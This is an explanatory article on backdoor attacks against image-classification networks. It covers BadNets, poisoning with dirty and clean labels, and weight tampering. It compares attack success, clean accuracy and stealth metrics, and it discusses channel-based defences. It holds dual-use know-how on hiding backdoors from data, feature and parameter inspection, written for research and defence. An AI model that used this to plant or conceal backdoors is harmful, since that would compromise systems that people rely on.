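# Trade-offs between stealth, effectiveness and removability in neural-network backdoor attacks

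## What a backdoor is and how it enters a network

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a mark chosen by the attacker. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are often millions of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules a network learns, and they are hard to work out from the weights, so an attacker who can influence the training or edit the weights afterwards can add a hidden rule. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes, this rule usually assigns every picture with the trigger to one target class and doesn't change how the network classifies other pictures.

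A backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it works when triggered and nobody notices or removes it first. Much of the research on backdoors is about whether these goals conflict, for example whether a backdoor that is harder to find must also be less reliable or easier to remove. If they do conflict, a defender who blocks the conspicuous attacks also gains some protection against the hidden ones, because an attacker who hides a backdoor must accept one that is weaker in some other way.

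### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put backdoors in a network that finds and classifies American road signs. The training data was a public set of 8,612 images sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers added copies of stop signs with a small picture pasted on, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled these copies as speed limits. They trained a separate network for each of three pictures (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower). The networks classified between 90.3 and 94.2 per cent of stop signs with the added picture as speed limits. On ordinary signs they averaged between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent accuracy, against 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it,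 and a backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably accept any of the three networks. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that a class-by-class check might well catch.

Backdoors and adversarial examples both cause a classifier to get altered images wrong. An adversarial example exploits a weakness already present in a clean network, so the attacker must search for a change that works and use whatever pattern the search finds. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has altered the network beforehand and can choose almost any trigger. In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, adding a yellow square to signs lowered a clean network's average accuracy only from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent. A network trained to give signs with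 that square a random wrong label scored 1.3 per cent on them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes hybrid attacks that need both a poisoned model and a specially computed change to the input.

An older kind of poisoning attack only lowers accuracy, either in general or on a whole class, by corrupting the training data. Testing the model on held-out data reveals the damage. The attack is also difficult to carry out on a large network because, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, an expressive model can memorise the bad examples and still perform well on clean data. Triggerless poisoning, which Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested alongside backdoors in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, typically makes the model misclassify one particular image, which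 the attacker does not have to alter. A backdoor instead works on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger.

### Routes in, and the access each one needs

Data poisoning requires the least of the attacker, who adds or alters some training examples and leaves the training to someone else. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set, such as an insider on the team that collects the data. They added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 and achieved attack success rates above 90 per cent. An outsider might also poison the data by posting altered images online for someone to collect. The method's weakness is that the people who run the training have the poisoned examples and can inspect them.

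*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) classifies attacks by how much of the training the attacker controls. Under partial control, the attacker can alter only the data and perhaps the labels. Under full control, the attacker trains the model, which is realistic when a firm pays an outside company to do the training. The trainer can poison the data, label it at will, and change the loss function, the score that training is meant to minimise. The customer can test the finished model and, if they get the weights as well as the outputs (white-box access), examine its insides, but they never see the training data.

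The backdoor can also survive when an unsuspecting user retrains part of the network for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs but 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger.

In parameter tampering, the attacker changes a model's weights directly and uses no poisoned data. This requires write access to the saved file at some point between the trainer and the user, or to the memory of the machine that runs the model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods also require a small set of clean images to work out which weights to change, while at least one needs neither data nor retraining. Checking the training data does not reveal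 any of these attacks, because the attacker has not altered it.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

Poisoned data come in two forms, which differ in their labels. A training example pairs an image $x$ with its label $y$. Xu and colleagues write the poisoned version as $(G_x(x), G_y(y))$, where $G_x$ alters the image and $G_y$ sets the label. In dirty-label poisoning, $G_y(y) = t$, where $t$ is the target class. For example, the attacker adds an image of a stop sign with a sticker to the training set and labels it as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, $G_y(y) = y$, so the label stays correct, and the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class.

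Wrong labels can expose poisoned images to anyone who inspects the training data. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to estimate how likely each image's label was in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. The 300 images with the least likely labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them obviously mislabelled. A random 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

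Correct labels make the trigger harder to teach. If a picture labelled "bird" plainly shows a bird, the network can classify it without learning the small pattern in the corner. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed. Even at 25 per cent poisoning, only one class passed 50 per cent success. They then made the images harder for a network to classify but still recognisable to a person, using either small adversarial perturbations or a generative model that shifted each image part of the way towards another class. This left the trigger as the easiest cue to learn. The attacker therefore avoids suspicious labels but has to change the pictures more, sometimes visibly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found obvious distortions in some published "clean-label" poisons, including a cat made unrecognisable by a triggerless attack.

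Clean labels matter only where somebody inspects the data. A malicious trainer has no reason to use them, and Guo and colleagues expect such an attacker to choose dirty labels, which are far more efficient.

### From visible stickers to hidden weights

The stickers used as triggers in 2017 were easy to see. In the same year, Chen and colleagues tried blending, in which each affected pixel becomes a weighted average of the original and the trigger, so that a low weight leaves only a faint pattern. Later attacks added no pattern. WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack rounds off its colour values. Defenders began to examine the features, the internal activations by which a network represents an input, because triggered images often cluster together there even when they look ordinary. Attackers responded with designs such as Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which weaken the association between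 trigger and target class during training so that the clusters of triggered and clean images overlap. The most recent work concerns the network's weights. Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that backdoors built to be stealthy in the input or the features still depended on a few prominent neurons, which defences that work on the parameters could find and disable. Their own attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks and finds that BppAttack is the stealthiest in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters.

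### Four aims and the trade-off frontier

The attacker's aims, then, are these:

- Success on triggered inputs: the model assigns nearly every input with the trigger to the target class, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share for which it does so, counted over inputs from other classes.
- Clean accuracy: the model classifies ordinary inputs about as well as an honest model would.
- Stealth: nothing in the inputs, the features or the weights gives the tampering away.
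- Resistance to removal: the trigger still works after someone has tried to repair the model.

Usage varies, and Guo and colleagues call clean accuracy "stealthiness at test time". It is better to treat clean accuracy and stealth separately, because a model can pass every accuracy test and still have a footprint, which is a measurable trace of the backdoor in its features or weights.

Suppose three attacks that assume the same access, with invented figures:

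| Invented attack | ASR | Clean accuracy | Caught on inspection | ASR after attempted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 94% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 93% | 15% | 30% |
| C | 85% | 91% | 40% | 20% |

The attacker wants high figures everywhere except under "caught on inspection". B beats C on every aim, so nobody has a reason to use C. B is much harder to catch than A but does worse on everything else, so an attacker has to choose between them. For a given level of attacker access, the trade-off frontier is the set of attacks that nobody can improve on one aim without losing on another. If these three were the only attacks possible, the frontier would be A and B. Comparing A with C alone would overstate how much an attacker has to give up on other aims to gain stealth.

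These three attacks are not the only ones possible. If someone published attack D, which matched A in three columns and was caught only 15 per cent of the time, A and B would both drop off the frontier. This would show that the trade-off between them reflected only what people had tried so far.

A negative correlation among published attacks does not prove that a frontier exists, and this caution applies to most of the evidence in this field. Tajalli and colleagues measured 76 configurations of their ten attacks and found that those with small footprints in the input tended to have larger ones in the parameters. The average rank correlation was weak, at −0.28 within datasets and −0.24 over all configurations together, and the attacks' designers had mostly worked on one kind of stealth at a time. Such a correlation could arise because the two kinds really conflict, or because few people had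 yet tried for both.

Varying one setting of an attack while holding the rest fixed is more informative. Gu and colleagues did this early on with their Swedish traffic-sign network. Before the retraining, they multiplied the weights feeding the neurons that respond to the trigger by factors from 1 to 100. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6 to 30.8 per cent, as intended, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, from 74.9 to 59.4 per cent. Each increase in the factor made the attack more effective and further reduced accuracy on ordinary signs. These results cover one method on one network, and a different method might achieve the same effect with a smaller loss of accuracy.

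Attacks that assume different access are not directly comparable. In measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, DFBA, an attack that writes its backdoor directly into the weights, reached an ASR of 100 per cent on all four datasets. Narcissus, a clean-label poisoning attack, ranged from 70.9 to 100 per cent at the higher of its poison rates (the share of training examples altered). A DFBA attacker can rewrite the model, whereas a Narcissus attacker can only contribute training images, so these results do not show that DFBA is the better design. Tajalli and colleagues decline to rank the attacks for this reason.

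Comparing attacks that assume equal access can still be unfair, because success can also depend on the network attacked. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reran a hidden-trigger backdoor attack in roughly its original conditions, on a small and now unusual network, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Its success rate was as low as 18 per cent against ResNet-18, a widely used network.

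## Attack success and clean accuracy

Researchers usually report two proportions for a backdoored network, its clean accuracy and its ASR. Write $f$ for the network, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ for the target class, and $(x, y)$ for a test image and its true label. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

The second formula is the one that Turner and colleagues use.

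### Leaving out the target class

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images of the target class, which cannot test a backdoor because the network should assign them to that class with or without the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues omit this condition from their formula. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, also omits it, defining ASR as successful trials divided by total trials.

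CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class. Suppose the backdoor no longer works, so the network ignores the trigger and still classifies images with 95 per cent accuracy. It will correctly assign about 950 of the 1,000 target-class images to the target class, which alone gives an attack success rate of 9.5 per cent when measured over all 10,000 images. Ordinary mistakes on the other classes add about half a percentage point. If target-class images are excluded, the same network scores about 0.6 per cent.

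If the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set and the network still assigns a share $r$ of that class's triggered images to it, the success rate over the whole test set is $(1-\pi)\,\text{ASR} + \pi r$, where ASR excludes the target class. Including that class hardly changes the result for an attack that succeeds 95 per cent of the time but distorts it greatly for one that barely works, so the choice matters most when checking whether a backdoor has failed.

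*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats 10 per cent as the lowest possible attack success rate on CIFAR-10 because a tenth of the images already have the target label. The paper's attack scored 13 per cent after one defence, which would be roughly 4 per cent if images from the target class were excluded. In tests by Pang and colleagues, an attack called ESB scored 10.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A backdoor that had no effect would produce both figures if the count included the target class, though Pang and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

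### When a fall in accuracy means something

On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured 94.7 per cent accuracy for a clean network and 94.5 per cent for one with a BadNets backdoor. The difference is 20 images out of 10,000. The standard error of a proportion, which is roughly how far it would typically move if the tester drew a different set of images, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.947 \times 0.053}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.22 \text{ percentage points.}$$

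The backdoored network's measured accuracy has almost the same standard error. If the two errors were independent, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 0.32 points, so a fall of 0.2 points is no evidence of harm. The test set would need about 100,000 images for that fall to be twice its standard error.

Testing both networks on the same images allows a sharper comparison, because only the images that exactly one network gets wrong affect the difference. If there are $d$ of these, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d}$ images. A gap of 20 images is at least twice its standard error only if $d$ is 100 or less. The networks made 530 and 550 errors, so they would have to share about 490 of them, which is a lot of agreement for two networks trained separately.

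Training is also partly random because it starts from random weights. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated BadNets and two other attacks with different random seeds, clean accuracy varied by up to about half a percentage point. One of their backdoored networks, made with the DFST attack, scored 95.0 per cent, higher than the clean network. A backdoor might still lower accuracy by 0.2 points, but a test of this size cannot detect so small a drop.

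Other drops in accuracy are too large to be noise. WaNet reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.3 to 66.8 per cent, and this 6.5-point drop is about ten times the standard error of the difference. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced FLIP, an attack that changes 3 per cent of the training labels and none of the images. Accuracy fell from 92.57 to 89.47 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points over three training runs.

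Pang and colleagues studied how attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy trade off as the share of triggered training images changes. They allowed accuracy to fall by at most 3 points and found that attacks could gain most of their ASR with a small part of that drop. They rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 for each attack, so their curves show the shape of the trade-off but not its size in points.

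### Harm to one class

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in a single class. If all 20 of the extra errors on CIFAR-10 fell in one class, that class would lose 2 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it would lose 20 points, because each class has only 100 test images. Gu and colleagues' bomb trigger caused this kind of concentrated loss, lowering accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs by 12 points.

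A clean-label attack alters images from the target class alone, so that class is the obvious place to look for a loss of accuracy. When Yu and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is a fifth of the target class, overall accuracy stayed at 93 per cent but accuracy on the target class fell from 94 to 92 per cent. This drop is only suggestive, because the figures are rounded to whole points and, with 1,000 test images in the class, each has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The sampling error for one class out of ten is about three times larger than for the full test set, so a careful tester needs more images.

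Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on the overall damage. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share of the target class, $E_{\text{train}}$ the network's error rate on the poisoned training set and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on new, clean images. With high probability,

$$E_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,E_{\text{train}} + \text{a term that shrinks as the training set grows.}$$

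The multiplier is 4 when $\alpha$ is close to zero and 4.5 when $\alpha$ is 1/5. A network that fits a large poisoned training set well will therefore also do well on clean images, so a backdoored network should be expected to have good clean accuracy. However, the bound covers only the overall error. With ten equal classes, an overall error of 1 per cent can mean an error of 10 per cent in one class and none in the others.

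### What ASR leaves out

ASR counts every success equally, however confident the network is in the target class. Pang and colleagues therefore also report the network's average confidence in that class when an attack succeeds. On a ten-class part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ESB had an ASR of 100 per cent with an average confidence of 0.50. Another attack, Latent Backdoor, had an ASR of 97.4 per cent with an average confidence of 0.99. The difference matters if the system rejects uncertain answers. Chen and colleagues, who attacked face recognition, counted a prediction only if its confidence was above 0.85. With an average of 0.50, at most 59 per cent of ESB's successes could have passed that threshold.

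A backdoor can also activate on untriggered images, at a rate of $\Pr[f(x) = t \mid y \neq t]$. Clean accuracy does not reveal this rate because it counts all mistakes alike. A network's accuracy could stay at 95 per cent while all its mistakes moved to the target class. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a related measure, label consistency, for an attack that needs no trigger in the input. An input scores 1 if the network always gives it the same label except when the backdoor activates, and 0 otherwise.

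Near-copies of the trigger need a separate test. Chen and colleagues measured how often a wrong trigger produced the target label on images from other classes, which ideally should never happen. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this test so that low-confidence errors also counted. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes an attack that makes a different trigger for each image. The paper also tests whether one image's trigger works on another. Its "cross-trigger accuracy", which is higher when triggers fail on other images, ranged from 88.16 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 96.80 per cent on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. The attack was less selective than its ASR of almost 100 per cent might suggest, although some of the shortfall is probably ordinary classification error.

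Finally, a single ASR may not be repeatable. In their main results, Tajalli and colleagues report an ASR of 98.5 per cent for WaNet on CIFAR-10, but over five training runs it ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 per cent. The ASRs of BadNets, Blend and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Pang and colleagues tested each attack on ten networks, with 100 triggered images per network. Their scores of 72.4 per cent for BadNets and 74.3 per cent for another attack, ABE, differ by less than one standard error, even before allowing for differences between the networks.

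### Triggers that already fool a clean network

Suppose a trigger sends 95 per cent of images to the target class. This does not yet show that the attacker's tampering achieved anything, because some triggers are adversarial perturbations that also mislead an honestly trained network. What the planted backdoor adds is

$$\Pr[f_b(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t] - \Pr[f_c(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t],$$

where $f_b$ is the backdoored network and $f_c$ is a network trained in the same way on clean data. If the clean network scores 1 per cent, the backdoor adds 94 points. If it scores 80 per cent, the backdoor adds only 15, and the attack is mostly an adversarial example.

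Even an ordinary trigger needs this baseline, because clean networks confuse some classes. Dey and Islam measured it for attacks on a single source class and found that a clean network assigned 0.1 per cent of triggered trucks to "deer" but 6.1 per cent of triggered dogs to "cat". An ASR of 6 per cent would therefore be a sign of a backdoor in the truck-to-deer attack but not in the dog-to-cat attack. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) also gives a clean network's results on each triggered test set for reference.

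The baseline matters more for clean-label attacks, whose designers often choose adversarial triggers because correct labels make an arbitrary pattern hard for a network to learn. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that poisons only 0.05 per cent of the training set. Yu and colleagues explain that the attacker uses a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's network, to find one pattern that pushes its predictions on many images towards the target class. Even without poisoning, the same search produces a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a network on many different inputs. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) also uses a universal adversarial trigger that carries information about the target class.

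Researchers must test the clean network with the trigger at the same strength the attacker uses at test time. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, the Narcissus trigger changed pixels by at most 0.063 in training and 0.188 at test time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger trigger is also more likely to fool a clean network.

Yu and colleagues' own trigger instead includes noise that pushes an image away from its true class, whatever that class is. On a poisoned training image, the noise hides the usual features of the target class, so the network has to rely on the trigger to fit the label. On a test image from another class, the noise will probably make a clean network misclassify the image, but not necessarily as the target class. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 11 per cent of the images would be classified as the target.

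They compared several triggers on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1 per cent of the training images and limiting every trigger to the same maximum change per pixel. A higher loss in the table means that a clean network is worse at recognising the true class of triggered images.

| Trigger | Clean network's loss | ASR after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the same for every image | 2.40 | 12% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 2.92 | 51% |
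| Adversarial perturbation made for each image | 8.92 | 22% |
| "Shortcut" noise that is very easy to learn | 1.19 | 30% |
| Adversarial and shortcut noise combined | 6.53 | 93% |

The perturbations made for each image confused the clean network most, yet after poisoning they gave an ASR of only 22 per cent. Fooling a clean network is evidently not enough to make a good trigger. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) reports a similar result with universal perturbations. Using one as the trigger was not reliable on its own, and high success required crafting the poisoned images as well. Both findings suggest that much of the attack's success comes from poisoning. Measuring how much requires the clean network's ASR, which cannot be worked out from the loss because the loss does not show which wrong class the network predicted.

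Even a perfect repair would lower the attack success rate only to the clean network's level.

### How a failed backdoor looks stealthy

When an attack fails because the network never learned the trigger, it still gets excellent scores on measures of stealth. Adding the trigger to an image hardly changes the network's internal activations, so triggered images stay among the others of their own class and no neuron responds unusually strongly to the trigger.

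An attack can appear stealthy because it failed to plant a backdoor. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests of BppAttack on Imagenette, a ten-class photograph set, cutting the poison rate from 5 to 0.3 per cent lowered the ASR from 73.6 to 1.02 per cent. It also lowered one measure of how strongly the trigger changes activations in the network's last convolutional layer from 59.2 to 0.394, a 150-fold drop. At the lower poison rate there was probably no backdoor to find, because the ASR was no higher than ordinary errors could produce. The clean network misclassified 12.3 per cent of images, and if its errors were spread evenly, it would send about 1.4 per cent of the other classes' images to the target class anyway.

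Changing the network architecture can have the same effect. BppAttack's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.8 per cent on ResNet-18 but 3.47 per cent on a small vision transformer, and the distance between triggered and clean features fell from 1.91 to 0.022. The trigger also affects the network's channels less when a backdoor partly fails. In the two WaNet runs with the weakest backdoors, a combined measure of this effect was 5.5 and 6.6, against 8.9 to 9.6 in the other runs.

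Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed attacks had distorted their rankings by removing the 25 of their 76 configurations with an attack success rate below 80 per cent. The same attacks still had the smallest footprints in the input, the features and the parameters. But the leaders in the features and the parameters, Adap-Patch and Grond respectively, now had only one configuration each, so the researchers retrained both configurations 14 more times. All 15 Grond runs and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs reached 80 per cent success. On two measures for each attack, every run had a smaller footprint than any of 28 comparison networks.

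Failure therefore does not explain why these two attacks score so well. Across all 76 configurations, however, those with an ASR close to 100 per cent left larger footprints in the features and parameters than the stealthiest ones did. There was almost no such trade-off in the input, where BppAttack and DFBA had both the smallest footprints and an ASR close to 100 per cent.

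## Stealth in the input, the features and the weights

No inspection could reveal a perfectly stealthy backdoor. Nobody can measure this kind of stealth, because nobody can list every inspection a defender might try. Tajalli and colleagues therefore treat it as an ideal and instead measure footprints in the input, the features and the weights. A large footprint gives a defender something to find, but a small one does not rule out that another measurement might find more. Getting past today's defences does not make an attack stealthy either, since a defence can overlook a footprint that is there.

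### Changes to the image

Suppose an image $x$ has $n$ colour values, each between 0 and 1, and write $x' = T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger. Two common measures of the change are

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

The $L_2$ distance combines the changes over the whole image, while the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, so they can rank the same two triggers in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an $L_2$ distance of 2.84 for a BadNets patch and 4.92 for a blended trigger, so the patch seems better hidden. The $L_\infty$ distances, 0.811 for the patch and 0.191 for the blend, suggest the opposite. A BadNets patch covers very few pixels (nine in the version that Xu and colleagues used) but changes some of them almost as far as possible. The blend changes nearly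 all of the image's 3,072 colour values, but the average change across the image is only 0.075.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared $L_2$ distance divided by $n$:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a fainter trigger. It is a rescaling of the MSE, so the two always rank attacks the same way and reporting both adds no information.

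Structural similarity (SSIM) is meant to be closer to human vision. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. For one window with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

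Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations that the two images produce in a separate network trained on ordinary photographs:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\big\| w_l \odot \big(\phi_l(x)_p - \phi_l(x')_p\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_p$ stands for the normalised activations of layer $l$ at position $p$, $N_l$ is the number of positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) already used LPIPS to define how invisible a trigger is.

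Tajalli and colleagues obtained these values on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Blend | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| Adap-Patch (test images) | 6.77 | 0.913 | 18.2 | 0.956 | 0.0120 |
| Grond | 1.62 | 0.035 | 30.7 | 0.934 | 0.0029 |

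SSIM averages over windows, so a small patch can be obvious and still score well. BadNets and Adap-Patch have the same SSIM, although the Adap-Patch trigger changes the image 2.4 times as much in $L_2$ norm.

LPIPS scores are nearly the same for the BadNets patch and WaNet's slight warp, but people find the warp harder to spot. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) asked people to pick out triggered images from clean ones. Participants missed 8.7 per cent of the patched images and 38.6 per cent of the warped ones. They also wrongly suspected 17.4 per cent of the clean images in the WaNet test, for an overall error rate of 28 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the warp was hard to see but still detectable.

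An input footprint also depends on which images the inspector sees. Adap-Patch uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Its $L_2$ distance is 2.06 for the poisoned training images, which is less than for BadNets, and 6.77 for the triggered test images. The attack would therefore seem stealthier to someone who checks the training data than to someone who screens incoming images.

### Position among the features

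If the features of poisoned images form a group of their own, a defender who has those features can pick the group out. The silhouette score measures this by treating the clean and the poisoned training images as two clusters. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the other one. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

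and the score is the average of $s_i$ over all images. A score near 1 means two well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Tajalli and colleagues measure the distances after applying t-SNE, a method that draws the features as points on a flat map and tries to keep neighbours together. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.507 at a 5 per cent poison rate and Adap-Patch scored 0.050 at 0.3 per cent.

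The silhouette score can mislead when the poisoned images form several groups, one for each class they came from. Spreading the images out in this way increases $a_i$ and lowers the score, even if every group stays well away from the clean images. WaNet's poisoned images split up like this. Tajalli and colleagues therefore introduce the class-specific Davies-Bouldin index (CDBI), which handles each original class separately. Let $B_t$ be the clean images of the target class and $P_p$ the poisoned images that came from class $p$. With $m$ such classes,

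$$\text{CDBI} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\frac{S(B_t) + S(P_p)}{M(B_t, P_p)},$$

where $S$ is the average distance of a group's members from its centre and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. If the groups have spreads of 2 and 1 and their centres are 6 apart, the index is 0.5. If the centres are only 1 apart, it is 3. A higher CDBI therefore means more overlap and a smaller footprint. On CIFAR-10 the silhouette score makes WaNet look better hidden than Blend (0.382 against 0.473), while CDBI favours Blend (0.738 against 0.641).

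CDBI does not account for a group's shape. If the poisoned images formed a ring around the clean ones, the two centres would coincide and the index would show almost perfect overlap. The index also depends on the map. Its values typically varied by 12 to 14 per cent when the researchers redrew the map, and on CIFAR-10 the attacks' ranking on the map had a correlation of only 0.52 with their ranking on the original features. The index is useful for comparing attacks on one stated map but means little as an absolute figure.

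Both measures use poisoned training images, which favours clean-label attacks. Their poisoned images really do belong to the target class, so it is natural for them to lie among its other members. The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) uses triggered test images instead. It projects the features onto a line, which turns each image into one number, then sorts the numbers for clean and triggered images and compares them in order. For $K$ lines with directions $v_k$, and $m$ images in each set, the basic sliced distance is

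$$\text{SWD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big|(v_k\cdot h)_{(i)} - (v_k\cdot h')_{(i)}\Big|,$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the clean and triggered features and $(i)$ marks the $i$-th smallest value. The discriminant version uses the network's weights to choose directions that help to separate the classes.

Narcissus shows how much measured stealth depends on which images are examined. With a poison rate of 0.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, this clean-label attack hid its poisoned training images very well, with a silhouette score of −0.007 and a CDBI of 5.92. Its triggered test images blended in no better than usual, with a DSWD of 1.90, about the same as for WaNet (1.83) and BppAttack (1.91) at higher poison rates.

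DSWD has no fixed scale. Doubling all of a network's features doubles the distance without making the groups easier to separate. DSWD also measures how far images move, not whether they form a cluster. When Tajalli and colleagues cut the BadNets poison rate from 5 to 0.3 per cent, the silhouette score fell from 0.507 to 0.355, but DSWD rose from 2.01 to 2.54. The ASR was 100 per cent in both cases, so a weaker backdoor does not explain the disagreement.

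### Reactions inside the network

A backdoor must also exist somewhere in the weights, often in a few channels that react strongly to the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, proposed two ways to look for such channels. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference that the trigger makes to the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$:

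$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\|_2,$$

where $D$ is a set of test images and $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to the channel. TAC requires the trigger, so a defender can't normally use it. It also confuses the backdoor with the size of the trigger, because a strong trigger changes the channels of a clean network too.

The other measure needs only the weights. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Computing this exactly for a deep network is impractical, but the layers give an upper bound for each channel:

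$$\big\|F_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}} \leq \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ denotes the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a difference between two inputs. The activation function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot stretch a difference further. Tajalli and colleagues call this bound UCLC.

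Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 and plotted the TAC and the bound for every channel. Most of the channels with an extreme TAC also had an unusually high bound, so someone without the trigger could use the bound to find them.

The bound can be too high because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. If one layer can double a difference and the next can triple it, the bound allows for a sixfold increase, but the first layer may stretch differences in directions that don't affect the second layer's output. Zheng and colleagues also replace the exact stretching factor of a convolution with an approximation that takes less computation. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, points out that their work does not fully discuss how the Lipschitz constants of single channels relate to that of the whole network, and that estimates of such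 constants are usually too high.

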